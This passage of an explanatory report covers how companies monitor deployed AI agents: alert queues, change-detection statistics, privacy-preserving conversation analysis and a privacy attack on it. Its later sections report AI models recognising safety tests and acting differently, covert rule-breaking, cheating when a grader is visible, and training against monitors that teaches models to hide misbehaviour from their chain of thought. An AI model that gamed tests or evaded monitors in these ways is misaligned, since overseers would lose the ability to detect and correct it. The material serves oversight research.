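The random sample also adds false alarms. In the example, 5% of the unflagged sessions is about 49,500 sessions, and the reviewer would wrongly flag 1% of them, or 495. It would find only about one extra real failure every four months. Putting these cases in the same queue would raise the total from 140 to about 636 a month and cut precision to 6.4%. A third stage can remove most of these false alarms before people see them. Without one, the company could treat the sample as a separate audit that needs no urgent response.

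### Alert fatigue and the size of the queue

Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that follows repeated false alarms. Someone who has opened 200 harmless sessions in a row will reasonably expect the next to be harmless too, and may approve it after a glance. Reviewers can therefore catch fewer failures in a larger queue than in a smaller one. Suppose that a careful reader recognises 95% of real failures and a hurried one 60% (both figures are invented). Careful readers of the 140 staged cases would find about 38 of the 40 real failures, while hurried readers of the 10,000 original flags would find 27 of 45.

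The company should start with the number of cases that its staff can read properly and set the thresholds to match. At half an hour each, 140 cases take 70 hours a month, about half of one person's working time. The cases don't arrive evenly, however, so staff need spare capacity. If cases arrive at random to a single person on duty and take varying times to handle, a standard formula from queueing theory gives:

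average wait = average handling time × *u* / (1 − *u*)

Here *u* is the share of the duty period that the person spends on cases. With someone on duty at all hours, 140 cases occupy about 10% of the time, and the average wait is about three minutes. With 636 cases, the share is 44% and the wait is 24 minutes. At 90%, the wait is four and a half hours. A team that is busy nearly all the time may therefore look efficient but respond too slowly to an emergency.

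Round-the-clock cover takes about five people even if they have little to read, since a month has 720 hours and one person works about 140. A small company may not be able to afford this. It can page someone at night only for alarms that are both severe and urgent, and leave the rest until morning. An automatic pause can cover the hours when nobody is on duty, but the company should first count how often it would stop harmless sessions. If the 100 harmless cases a month arrive evenly and staff work from nine to five on weekdays, about 76 will arrive when nobody is there. Pausing all of those sessions would probably annoy customers more than the monitoring does.

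Grouping related alarms also helps. In the experiment with synthetic financial documents described earlier, one fault set off the same monitor about 46 times in every run, though an engineer would have only one problem to fix. Each case should include what the agent was asked to do, what it did, which evidence raised the alarm, and whether the action can still be stopped or reversed, so that the reader can make a decision. If there are still more cases than people can read, the company should record which ones nobody read, because otherwise they will look like cases that someone cleared.

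### Detecting a change in the failure rate

Some problems are visible only as a rise in the number of incidents. An agent service with 50 unauthorised actions a month already has a problem, but a rise to 100 after a software update means something new has gone wrong. During training, OpenAI tracks changes in misalignment flags from one step to the next and uses them to help decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run.

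In the running example, the raw flags from the first-stage check would be useless for this. If failures doubled, the monthly total would rise by 45, from about 10,045 to 10,090, but chance alone commonly moves it by about 100. Cases that are flagged at both stages and then confirmed by people are a much better signal. Assuming that people recognise all the real failures among them, the company confirms about 40 a month, or an average of 0.675 per half-day. If the failure rate doubled, this average would rise to 1.35.

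A simple rule would sound an alarm whenever a single half-day had five or more confirmed failures. This would produce a false alarm about once in 748 days, but after a doubling it would take 40 days on average to react, because it ignores a long run of slightly high counts. A cumulative sum chart adds those small excesses together:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*)

Here *x*ₜ is the latest count and *k* is a reference value between the normal level and the level the company wants to detect. The sum *S*ₜ starts at zero, and the chart raises an alarm when it exceeds a threshold *h*. The sum rises when a count is above *k* and falls when a count is below it. It never falls below zero, so a long quiet period can't offset a later rise.

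For counts like these, the best *k* is the difference between the two levels divided by the logarithm of their ratio, which is 0.675 / 0.693, or about 0.97. The company can round this to 1. Suppose *h* is 5 and the half-days after a faulty update bring 2, 0, 3, 1, 2, 1, 3 and 2 confirmed failures. The sum goes 1, 0, 2, 2, 3, 3, 5, 6, so the alarm sounds after four days, although none of those counts would have triggered the simple rule.

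That run was quicker than average. The table shows the average times for different thresholds, assuming failures occur independently and the chart is at zero when the change begins.

| Threshold *h* | Average time to a false alarm | Average delay in detecting a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63 days | 4.9 days |
| 4 | 142 days | 6.3 days |
| 5 | 307 days | 7.7 days |
| 6 | 657 days | 9.1 days |
| 7 | 1,391 days | 10.5 days |

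Each step up in the threshold *h* roughly doubles the time to a false alarm but adds only about 1.4 days of delay, so a company with one chart can set it fairly high. But companies rarely have only one chart, and twenty separate charts, each with a false alarm every 307 days, would together produce one about every 15 days.

### Why repeated significance tests mislead

An engineer might instead run an ordinary significance test at the 5% level each morning to check whether the failure rate has risen. If the engineer runs the test only once, on an amount of data fixed in advance, the probability of a false alarm is 5%. Repeating the test raises the probability of at least one false alarm. With independent data each day, that probability over 30 days is 1 − 0.95^30, or 79%.

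Testing the accumulated data reduces the problem, because successive tests share most of their data, but doesn't remove it. For normally distributed measurements, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14% after five equally spaced tests, 19% after ten and 25% after 20. If the testing never stops, the chance eventually reaches 100%.

False alarms also add up within a session. If a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate checks each of an agent's 40 tool calls, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 33% of harmless sessions at least once (1 − 0.99^40).

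### Tests that stay valid under continuous checking

An always-valid test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often someone looks. One way to build such a test is to keep a running measure of evidence that starts at 1. After each half-day, the company multiplies it by the probability of the observed count at the doubled failure rate, divided by its probability at the normal rate. With the figures above, the factor for a count *x* is:

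2^*x* × *e*^(−0.675), or about 0.51 × 2^*x*

A half-day with no failures nearly halves the evidence. One failure leaves it almost unchanged, two failures double it, and three quadruple it. The company raises an alarm if the evidence ever reaches 20.

If the failure rate is normal, the evidence behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, and its average stays at exactly 1. A gambler who starts with £1 and can't go into debt has at most a one in 20 chance of ever holding £20, because otherwise the average would have to exceed £1. The evidence likewise has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 and setting off a false alarm, even if it is checked every hour for the whole life of the test.

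If failures have already doubled when the test begins, the evidence takes about a week on average to reach 20. It takes much longer if they double later. After 30 normal days, the evidence will typically have shrunk to about four millionths, and if failures then doubled, it would need about 24 days just to return to 1.

The cumulative sum chart avoids this delay. With *k* close to 1, its sum is nearly the logarithm (to base 2) of the same evidence, reset to zero whenever it would become negative. The resets help the chart detect late changes quickly, but they also make an eventual false alarm certain. The always-valid test suits a question with a clear starting point, such as whether a new software version is worse than the old one, while the cumulative sum chart is better for a service that runs for years and could fail at any time.

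### Sequential monitoring of language models

Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to AI services. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, describe work by Schirmer and colleagues that treats monitoring a language model for safety as a sequential decision. The monitor receives a safety signal at each step and raises an alarm once the stream of signals indicates that the risk has passed a threshold. Because the monitor can use the whole stream, several mildly suspicious steps can count for more than a single odd one.

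Prediction-powered risk monitoring, a method by Zhang and colleagues, combines machine labels with a few true ones, as prediction-powered inference does, but gives a lower bound on the risk that holds at all times simultaneously. Suppose a company tolerates a minor fault in 5% of sessions. If the estimate rises to 6.5% but the lower bound is 4.8%, the company keeps collecting labels. If the bound later rises above 5%, the company raises an alarm. The method guarantees a limit on the false alarm rate. Rare failures remain difficult to monitor because a small labelled sample may not contain any.

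Banerjee and Raju's own proposal, CENTRY, also tries to identify the source of a change. It predicts how a system will interact with its surroundings, measures how far the observed behaviour departs from the prediction, and estimates whether the data, the hardware or the model is the likely cause. They derive formulas for its false alarms and detection delay, but these hold only under assumptions stated for each result. They acknowledge that behaviour alone may not be enough to tell the three sources apart.

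### When the service changes around the monitor

A drift alarm signals that a service's statistics have changed, even if no single session looks wrong. Its reliability depends on the normal pattern staying the same, which it often doesn't in a live service.

Pan and colleagues point out that failures in field records are often related, while many standard methods assume that they are not. This can make false alarms much more frequent. If the invented service's confirmed failures had the same average number but always came in pairs, perhaps because one mistake usually led to another, the chart with *h* = 5 would give a false alarm every 44 days instead of every 307. Counting related failures as one incident largely solves this, as long as the company also tracks the size of incidents.

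Growth in traffic can also cause false alarms. If traffic rose by 20% and the agent behaved as before, the average half-day would have 0.81 confirmed failures instead of 0.675, and the same chart would give a false alarm about every 80 days. The company can prevent this by adjusting *k* to the number of sessions in each half-day, which also accounts for quiet nights and weekends.

Changes in what people ask for are harder to correct for. OpenAI notes that shifts in users, tasks and settings complicate comparisons between models, so it removes identifying details from a fixed set of past conversations and has different models continue from the same point. If a new model does worse on these conversations, a change in users can't explain the difference. If the models do equally well but the live failure rate has risen, the company should look at what its customers are now asking the agent to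 do. It then needs a way to study their conversations without reading them.

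## Finding harmful patterns without reading private conversations

Clio, which Anthropic introduced in December 2024, lets the company's staff study how people use Claude without opening individual conversations. Software reads the conversations and sorts them into groups, and staff see only a title, a short description and statistics for each group. Staff don't have to decide in advance what to look for, so it can reveal problems that a list of known failures leaves out.

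### How Clio works

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a process with five main steps:

1. A small model extracts attributes from each conversation, such as its language and what the user asked for. Its instructions are to use at most two sentences and leave out names, places and other private details.
2. Another model turns each description of a request into a list of 768 numbers, so that requests with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then forms groups. It assigns each conversation to the nearest of *k* centre points, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups settle.
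3. A larger model reads 50 descriptions from inside a group and 50 from just outside it. It writes a title and a two-sentence summary of what sets the group apart, again without private details.
4. The software drops groups with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. A further model removes any group whose summary still contains private information.
5. A model arranges the remaining groups in a hierarchy, so that staff can start with a few dozen broad categories and work down to thousands of narrow ones.

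Tamkin and colleagues estimate that this costs $48.81 for 100,000 conversations averaging 1,000 tokens. At that price, the invented agent service could process its 1,000,000 monthly sessions for about $490, but agent sessions are often much longer, which would raise the cost.

### Tests of accuracy and privacy

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio placed 94% of them under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful subjects, it placed 84% correctly. They attribute the drop partly to the models' evasiveness about such subjects, which also made the artificial conversations worse.

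People also checked summaries of 200 real conversations and judged 96% accurate. The main mistakes came in long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some of the requests. This is a concern when monitoring agents, because a summary could leave out an unauthorised action that was one small step in a long session.

To test privacy, a model scored material from 5,000 conversations from 1 (identifies a person) to 5 (identifies nobody), where 3 or more was acceptable. About 10% of the raw conversations scored below 3. This fell to about 1.5% after the first step, and no group summary scored below 4.

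The scoring model had earlier judged 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly, but the researchers made the private examples by inserting invented details, such as names and addresses, into harmless summaries. The test is therefore better evidence of how well the model recognises obvious identifiers than of how well it recognises ordinary facts, such as an age and an illness, that identify someone only in combination.

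### Coordinated abuse and classifier errors

Grouping conversations can expose abuse that looks harmless in any single conversation. In one large group, many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them. In another group, many accounts used an identical complex prompt to start sexually explicit role-play. A third investigation found accounts reselling access to Claude.

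Anthropic also used Clio to look for errors in its safety classifiers. Claude rated how concerning each of 500,000 conversations was, and the researchers compared each group's average rating with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures generally rose together, with a correlation of 0.71, so the groups where they disagreed were worth examining. The classifiers wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, security-related programming questions, and Dungeons & Dragons combat statistics. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Some disagreements may have been Claude's mistakes, since its ratings matched human ones well but not perfectly.

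For safety investigations, Anthropic turns off two privacy protections, the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can link the results to individual accounts. Otherwise they could not trace a suspicious group to the people behind it. The good privacy scores therefore apply to research on general use but not to the investigations that end in bans.

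### Later systems and studies

Anthropic has since applied the tool to agents. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines millions of interactions to see how much freedom people give agents and whether the agents' actions are risky. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls made through Anthropic's public interface for developers, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Another Anthropic study covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people.

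In spring 2026, Anthropic let research groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR design and run their own studies through the tool, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports that more than half of roughly 250,000 conversations involved people delegating consequential tasks. These studies mostly describe ordinary use. OpenAI's search for conversations in which the user's mood worsens, described earlier, is aimed more directly at failures.

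*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) outlines similar systems at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. OpenAI's system removes identifying details, assigns labels from fixed lists and publishes only results that combine data from 100 users. Fixed labels leave less room for private details than free text does, but they can't describe a problem that no label covers.

### Differential privacy

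Clio's protections depend on models following instructions to omit private details, and nobody can prove that they always will. Differential privacy instead adds random noise to a calculation so that including or removing any one record changes the likely output only slightly, within a mathematical limit.

Suppose that *x* and *x*′ are two sets of conversations that differ by one conversation. A method *M* satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every set of possible outputs *E*:

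Pr[*M*(*x*) in *E*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*x*′) in *E*] + δ

A smaller ε makes the limit tighter, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. If an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain conversation is in the data, and δ is zero, seeing the output can raise that estimate to at most 73% when ε is 1 and at most 99.3% when ε is 5.

Counts are easy to protect. At ε = 1, a company can publish the number of sessions with a particular failure after adding a random number that is typically about 1 away from zero, so a true count of 50 might come out as 49 or 52. Adding noise to a written summary is harder.

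In *Urania*, Google researchers Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) introduce a system that solves this by adding the noise before a model writes anything. The grouping algorithm adds noise when it chooses each group's centre point. The software then adds noise to the group sizes and skips small groups. For a sample of conversations in each remaining group, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. The software adds noise to the keyword counts, and a model writes the summary from the most common keywords without seeing the conversations.

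Each step uses some of the privacy limit, so the totals below are the sums of the ε values Liu and colleagues chose for each step. They tested several settings on public chatbot conversations and measured how many topics from a simplified version of Clio remained.

| Privacy setting | Total ε | Topics kept |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | no limit | 91% |
| Very low | 17 | 72% |
| Low | 14 | 46% |
| Medium | 8 | 27% |
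| High | 5 | 8% |

The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the very low setting to 300 at the high setting. When a language model compared pairs of summaries, it chose Urania's 62–70% of the time. This is weak evidence of quality, because a model that scored the summaries separately gave both kinds less than 1.4 out of 5 on average.

The guarantee is also looser than it may seem. Even the strictest setting has an ε of 5, although this is a worst-case bound and the actual leakage may be much smaller. The guarantee covers each conversation separately, so the combined ε for a user with ten conversations could be ten times as high. Liu and colleagues leave user-level protection to future work.

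*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) explains that Google has used Urania to study requests to generate and edit images because its analysts could not view the individual images and conversations. The method suits the study of broad trends, but a safety team using it to look for rare failures would probably miss most of them.

### How much private information can still leak

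Annamalai and colleagues tested whether summaries like Clio's can still reveal private information. They found that an outsider who adds conversations to the data and reads the resulting summaries can sometimes learn private details from someone else's conversation. They ran the tests on their own copy of Clio, using artificial medical conversations mixed in with 1,000 real ones from a public dataset.

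The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom. When the copy ran on Claude models, the attacker identified the illness in 39% of cases, compared with 22% for an educated guess without the summaries. When the attacker was allowed to decline to answer if unsure, every answer was right with the Claude models, but the attacker answered in only 17% of cases.

Larger datasets gave better protection. When the attacker knew five symptoms, it gave confident answers for 26% of targets in a dataset of 1,000 conversations, 8% in one of 10,000 and 2% in one of 100,000. Clio often processes a million conversations or more, so the risk to a typical user is probably low. But even with 100,000 conversations, the attacker learned the illness with certainty in two of the 100 test cases.

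Annamalai and colleagues ran Clio's final privacy check on 163 summaries from which the attacker had extracted an illness, and the check flagged none of them. The checking model gave more than half of them the top privacy score, on the grounds that they contained no names and that age and gender were common information.

Urania resisted the attack better. At ε = 25, only 15–51% of the attacker's confident answers were right, depending on the models used. At ε = 50, the share rose to 100% with one family of models. Kairouz is an author of both *Urania* and *CLIOPATRA*, so a comparison by an unconnected group would be useful.

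Anthropic acknowledged the general risk, commented on how feasible the attack would be, and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. In a later audit for the 2026 pilot, outside auditors could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues object that the auditors did not consider an attacker who can both add conversations and see the results, a threat that became more plausible once Anthropic opened the tool to outside researchers and published summaries. The two results are compatible because the audit and the attack rested on different assumptions about what an outsider could do.

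### Failures smaller than the smallest group

Minimum group sizes protect users, but they can hide failures. Suppose the invented agent service suppresses every group with fewer than 100 sessions. Its 50 unauthorised actions a month will then never appear in a monthly report, even if the software puts all 50 in one group.

Clio may well scatter sessions in which an agent causes harm across different groups, because it sorts sessions by what the user asked for. If an agent deletes the wrong files while tidying a folder, Clio will probably group that session with thousands of ordinary tidying sessions. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio is not useful for finding rare events, even serious ones.

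One remedy is a longer window. If the 50 cases do form one group, the group will reach 100 cases in two months on average, and a three-month report would almost certainly include it. By then about 150 unauthorised actions will have occurred, and the company will have had to keep the conversations for longer. A longer window does not help if the minimum also requires 100 separate accounts and all the cases come from 20 customers.

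The company can instead add a targeted attribute by asking, for every session, whether the agent did something that the user had not authorised. If the answers had the same error rates as the first-stage check, the resulting group would contain about 10,045 sessions, and its summary would mostly describe false alarms. After the second-stage review, about 140 sessions would remain, including 40 real failures. That is enough to meet the minimum, but if the software split them into two equal groups, both would fall below it and neither would appear.

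A noisy count does not need the minimum. At ε = 1, the company could publish the count of 140 sessions with an error of one or two. If failures doubled, the count would rise to about 180, well beyond the usual monthly variation of about 12. The staff would know that something had changed but not what the agents were doing.

To find out, someone usually has to read some of the sessions. Reading all 140 would open 0.014% of the month's traffic, including about 100 harmless sessions. At Anthropic, only a small number of authorised staff can open users' conversations, and only for limited purposes such as enforcing the company's rules. Those investigating suspicious groups work in a secure environment. *It’s their job to keep AI from destroying everything* reports that an internal Slack channel also shares automated flags on what each team does with Clio, which leaves a record of its use.

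A company can also require staff to record a reason each time they access private conversations. The record would name the case, the sessions needed, the person who approved the request and the date when access ends. Someone outside the team would check the records later. In emergencies, staff need to be able to get access first and approval afterwards, because strict limits can slow repairs, as Anthropic found during its infrastructure faults of 2025.

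The invented service could sensibly publish the noisy count every month and open sessions only when the count rises or a serious case needs investigation. Longer windows are better for tracking slow changes in how customers use the service, because a delay of several months does little harm there.

### Whether aggregate analysis is surveillance

Tamkin and colleagues compare Clio to Google Trends, which shows what people search for without showing who they are. They point out that Clio lets Anthropic discover misuse without having people read millions of conversations. They also describe limits on its use, including that it does not support analysis by location. They say that Anthropic published how the system works and consulted civil society groups.

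The same researchers concede that users may find the system invasive, that someone could misuse it to violate civil liberties, and that a summary can reveal something sensitive about a community without identifying any member. The experts they consulted also raised the question of government access to the data.

Even if no summary ever leaks, software still reads private conversations, and users can't see what it recorded about them. People who know this may stop asking about an illness or a legal problem. Another objection is that cost limits this kind of analysis less than it used to. No company could pay people to read millions of conversations, but software can now summarise 100,000 for about $50.

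The comparison with Google Trends is fairly convincing for statistics that nobody can trace to a person. It fails for safety investigations, which are surveillance in the ordinary sense because staff can link a group of conversations to particular accounts and ban them. These investigations may still be justified, but that must be because of the harm they prevent and the limits on who can use them, not the privacy of the published summaries.

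### Contracts that forbid data retention

Some business customers have zero-retention agreements, under which the AI company does not store their conversations. Anthropic excludes certain accounts from Clio, including trusted organisations with such agreements. The company can still run a classifier or an activation probe while it handles a request, and can block the answer if necessary. It may also be able to keep a count of the flags if the contract allows it.

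But if no text or summary remains, the company can't group those conversations with others or look for the same prompt across many accounts. It would miss abuse like the search-engine scheme, in which no single conversation broke the rules. It also can't recheck old sessions the way Anthropic did after the gap in its biological-risk monitoring.

If zero-retention customers accounted for 20% of the invented service's sessions and failures were as common among them as among other customers, the grouping software would have 80% coverage. It would miss ten of the 50 unauthorised actions each month and, at 40 a month, would take two and a half months to reach the minimum of 100. A customer can keep and monitor its own records, but they cover only its own sessions and would not reveal a pattern spread across several customers.

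## When monitoring changes how the AI behaves

The calculations so far assume that an AI system behaves the same way whether or not anyone is monitoring it. This can be wrong for three reasons. A model may recognise a test and act differently. Developers may use a monitor's results in training, which can teach the model to look harmless. An agent may also change the monitoring itself while doing its work. These problems need separate remedies, since making a test more realistic does not fix a monitor that training has already weakened.

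### How models recognise tests

Most safety tests are easy to recognise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own work into tests and real use. It classed at least 98.9% of the records from every kind of traditional test as tests, but only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that stronger models notice subtler cues, including inconsistent tool responses and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a certain behaviour. Newer models may therefore recognise tests that earlier models took for real use.

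A model that can spot a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested, so researchers also search its chain of thought for signs that it has. According to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 remarked in perhaps 1 or 2% of cases that a scenario might be a test. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a joint study with the testing organisation Apollo Research, found that the share of such remarks on alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6% during one stage of o3's training. This happened even though that stage was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no alignment tests. The study uses "metagaming" to mean any reasoning about how someone grades, rewards or oversees a task.

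An earlier experiment by OpenAI and Apollo shows that models' thoughts about being tested can affect their behaviour. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that covert rule-breaking became more common when the researchers removed references to being tested from the models' reasoning text, and less common when they added them. The models' test results had therefore made them look safer than they were.

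The same article describes how Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder to look for suspicions that Claude Opus 4.6 had not written down. One part of the autoencoder turns a model's activations into a plain English description, and the other predicts the activations from that description alone. Anthropic trains the two parts together to make the predicted activations match the originals, so the description has to carry much of the information in the originals.

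In one test, Opus 4.6 learned that the engineer planning to shut it down was having an affair, which gave it an opportunity for blackmail. It refused on ethical grounds, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but descriptions of its activations included the phrase "safety evaluation context". In ten of the 16 evaluations Anthropic ran, this method detected recognition of a test more than 5% of the time, while the rate in written reasoning stayed near zero in most of them.

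These descriptions get the general topic right about 64% of the time and specific quotations or numbers only 24% of the time, so one description is weak evidence that a model suspected anything. A designer can get stronger evidence by also running the method on ordinary conversations and looking for a consistent difference. Even a real suspicion may not have changed the model's behaviour, since Opus 4.6 might have refused to blackmail the engineer anyway.

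Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may be better at recognising tests, and at understanding how the company monitors them, than its researchers believe.

### Better behaviour in real use than in tests

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that, for one kind of safety behaviour, models behaved worse when they thought they were in a test, the opposite of what one might expect. Hsu and Arnesen tested whether six OpenAI models respected warnings they came across during a task, then used anonymised Codex records to look at how the same models handled comparable moments in real work.

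All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned a test in their reasoning in 57.0–83.7% of test cases and 4.6–23.5% of real ones, depending on the model.

Much of the gap seems to come from differences in what the models thought the test was measuring. They succeeded in 61.3% of the attempts where they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of those where they thought it was about resisting prompt injection (malicious instructions planted in material that an agent reads). A model that mistakes a genuine warning for a planted instruction has a reason to ignore it.

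Those two groups of attempts might have differed in other ways, so Hsu and Arnesen also varied what they told the agents. Telling them that this was a test made no significant difference. Telling them the correct objective or a wrong one shifted the success rate substantially, in opposite directions. This makes the explanation fairly convincing for this test, although the test cases and real cases matched only roughly and six models is a small sample. The test was still useful for comparing models, because models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use.

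Infobae's figures also show that models sometimes suspect a test during real work. Williams and colleagues found such suspicions in only 0.018% of ordinary ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.2, compared with 4.6–23.5% in the Codex cases. The models and methods differed, and the warnings in the Codex cases may also have aroused suspicion. A commenter in *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating*, an online discussion of the paper by Williams and colleagues, notes that tool errors and other surprises make models suspect a test in both real and simulated use. If so, models are most likely to suspect a test when something unusual is happening, which is also when a safety team most needs to see their normal behaviour.

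A visible grader can bring out bad behaviour too. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 study in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on flawed tasks. The model learned to cheat on graded tasks but otherwise behaved no worse than the ordinary version. It refused to help with a terrorist plot, for example. But the researchers could get it to do things it had refused to do by telling it that it would be graded and putting a grader in plain view.

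A designer who suspects this kind of dependence can change what a model believes about its situation and see whether its behaviour changes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to test whether a model is seeking reward. It describes a game-playing agent that was rewarded in training for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right, which looked the same as seeking the coin until someone moved it.

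### Watching real use and replaying it

Monitoring that only copies records gives the model no new clues that it is being monitored, because its environment stays the same and its instructions don't mention a monitor. It therefore gives better evidence of how the model normally behaves than an artificial test does. But it may take a long time to reveal a rare failure, and if a safeguard blocks an action, nobody learns what the model would have done next. It also can't assess a model before release.

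Replay partly solves this last problem. Williams and colleagues describe these steps:

1. They take random ChatGPT conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. The new model writes the next answer.
3. AI graders look for known kinds of failure and for new ones.
4. The researchers use the results to predict how often each failure will happen, then check the predictions with the same graders after release.

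They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.2, they also compared signs of test recognition in replayed conversations, real ones and traditional tests:

| Sign of test recognition | Real use | Replay | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model classes the record as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
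| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

The predictions were useful, but their accuracy was uneven. In 13 cases, a type of prohibited content became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one model to the next. Replay predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of these cases, while a set of deliberately difficult prompts did so in seven. For GPT-5.4, however, replay was no more accurate overall than assuming that every failure would be as common as with the previous model. The worst error was for answers in which the model used the web browser as a calculator but presented this as a search. Replay predicted 1.7 such answers per 100,000, and the true figure was 35.2. Differences between the replay software and the live service seem to have caused most of the largest errors.

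Agents are harder to replay because each step depends on what their tools return. If the new model opens a file that the old one didn't, there is no recorded result to show it. Williams and colleagues had another language model invent plausible results, using the original record, a copy of the code from the time, examples of past tool calls and read-only access to some services. They then showed a language model judge a real run and a simulated one and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated run 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

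Replay can't show how users would respond to the new model, because it produces only the next answer or run. It also misses failures that depend on new abilities or tools if nobody used them in the old conversations. Very rare failures remain hard to find. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 9.5% chance of appearing in a replay of one million.

### Training on a monitor's verdicts

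Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. If a monitor's flag lowers the score, the model can raise its score either by no longer misbehaving or by misbehaving in ways the monitor doesn't detect, and training rewards both equally.

In the running example, the company can't tell from the number of flags which has happened. Suppose it trains its agent on the cheap check's verdicts, and the real failures flagged each month fall by half, from 45 to about 22. The agent may now be taking 25 unauthorised actions a month instead of 50, with the check still catching 90% of them. Or it may still be taking 50, with the check now catching only 45%.

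The unflagged sessions would contain two or three failures in the first case and about 27 in the second. Reading a random 5% of those sessions, as in the earlier audit, would give about a 12% chance of finding at least one failure in the first case and about a 76% chance in the second. A second monitor that has never influenced training would also help. If its flags stay steady while the first monitor's fall, the agent has probably learned to avoid being flagged by the first monitor.

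In OpenAI's March 2025 paper *CoT Monitoring*, an older model, GPT-4o, read the chains of thought of an advanced reasoning model during its training. GPT-4o detected cheating on programming tasks much better than a monitor that saw only actions and outputs. OpenAI also showed that rewarding good-looking reasoning could lead a model to leave out incriminating thoughts while it continued to misbehave. It therefore adopted a policy against grading chains of thought directly.

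A commenter in *OpenAI detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*, an online discussion of the work, relayed the objection that this kind of cheating was simple enough to do without written reasoning. If so, the experiment shows less about harder tasks, where a model has to write down its plan to carry it out. Simple misbehaviour may also escape a monitor that relies on the reasoning text.

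It is hard to tell what a model has learned even when the results look good. In one alignment test, o3's metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples between the end of capabilities training and release, while misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI and Apollo could not yet say whether the model had stopped reasoning about oversight or had only stopped writing it down. On an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%.

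### Chains of thought graded by accident

OpenAI later broke its own policy by accident. In 2026, it used a new automated search of its past training runs and found that some graders had been able to read the chains of thought of the models they were scoring. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller or faster models, but not GPT-5.5. OpenAI found no clear decline in how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the reasoning text (monitorability), but it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

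Before publication, OpenAI gave a draft to Redwood Research, which published its assessment as *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The reviewer largely agreed with OpenAI and wrote that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused about releasing these models. Given this evidence, a large effect on the models' reasoning was unlikely, because it would have been easy to measure.

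A small effect on rare but important thoughts was harder to exclude. Redwood Research illustrated this with a rough upper limit, supposing that the accident affected 1.5% of training and that seeing the reasoning changed a grader's score 1% of the time. That would be 0.015% of the training, or 1.5 billion tokens if the whole run involved ten trillion. This is more reinforcement learning than most experiments on the subject have used. Nearly all of OpenAI's own experiments had more affected samples than any of the released models, but they tested other properties of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounded. The reviewer put the chance that the accident had taught these models to suppress signs of power-seeking or similar goals at perhaps 3%.

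Even then, the reasoning would probably reveal an attempt to do damage. The bigger problem would be the loss of evidence about the model's general aims, which could help developers correct the model and avoid passing the problem on to later ones.

Anthropic has accidentally trained against its models' chains of thought more than once. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward calculation for Claude Mythos. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic had already found a smaller error of the same kind in Opus 4.6, and the article argues that it should have made changes then to prevent another.

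A model's reasoning may become unreliable even if developers never grade it directly. Redwood Research points out that new models often train on the outputs of older ones and could inherit unreliable reasoning from them. Training that scores only a model's final answers can also change how it reasons.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability

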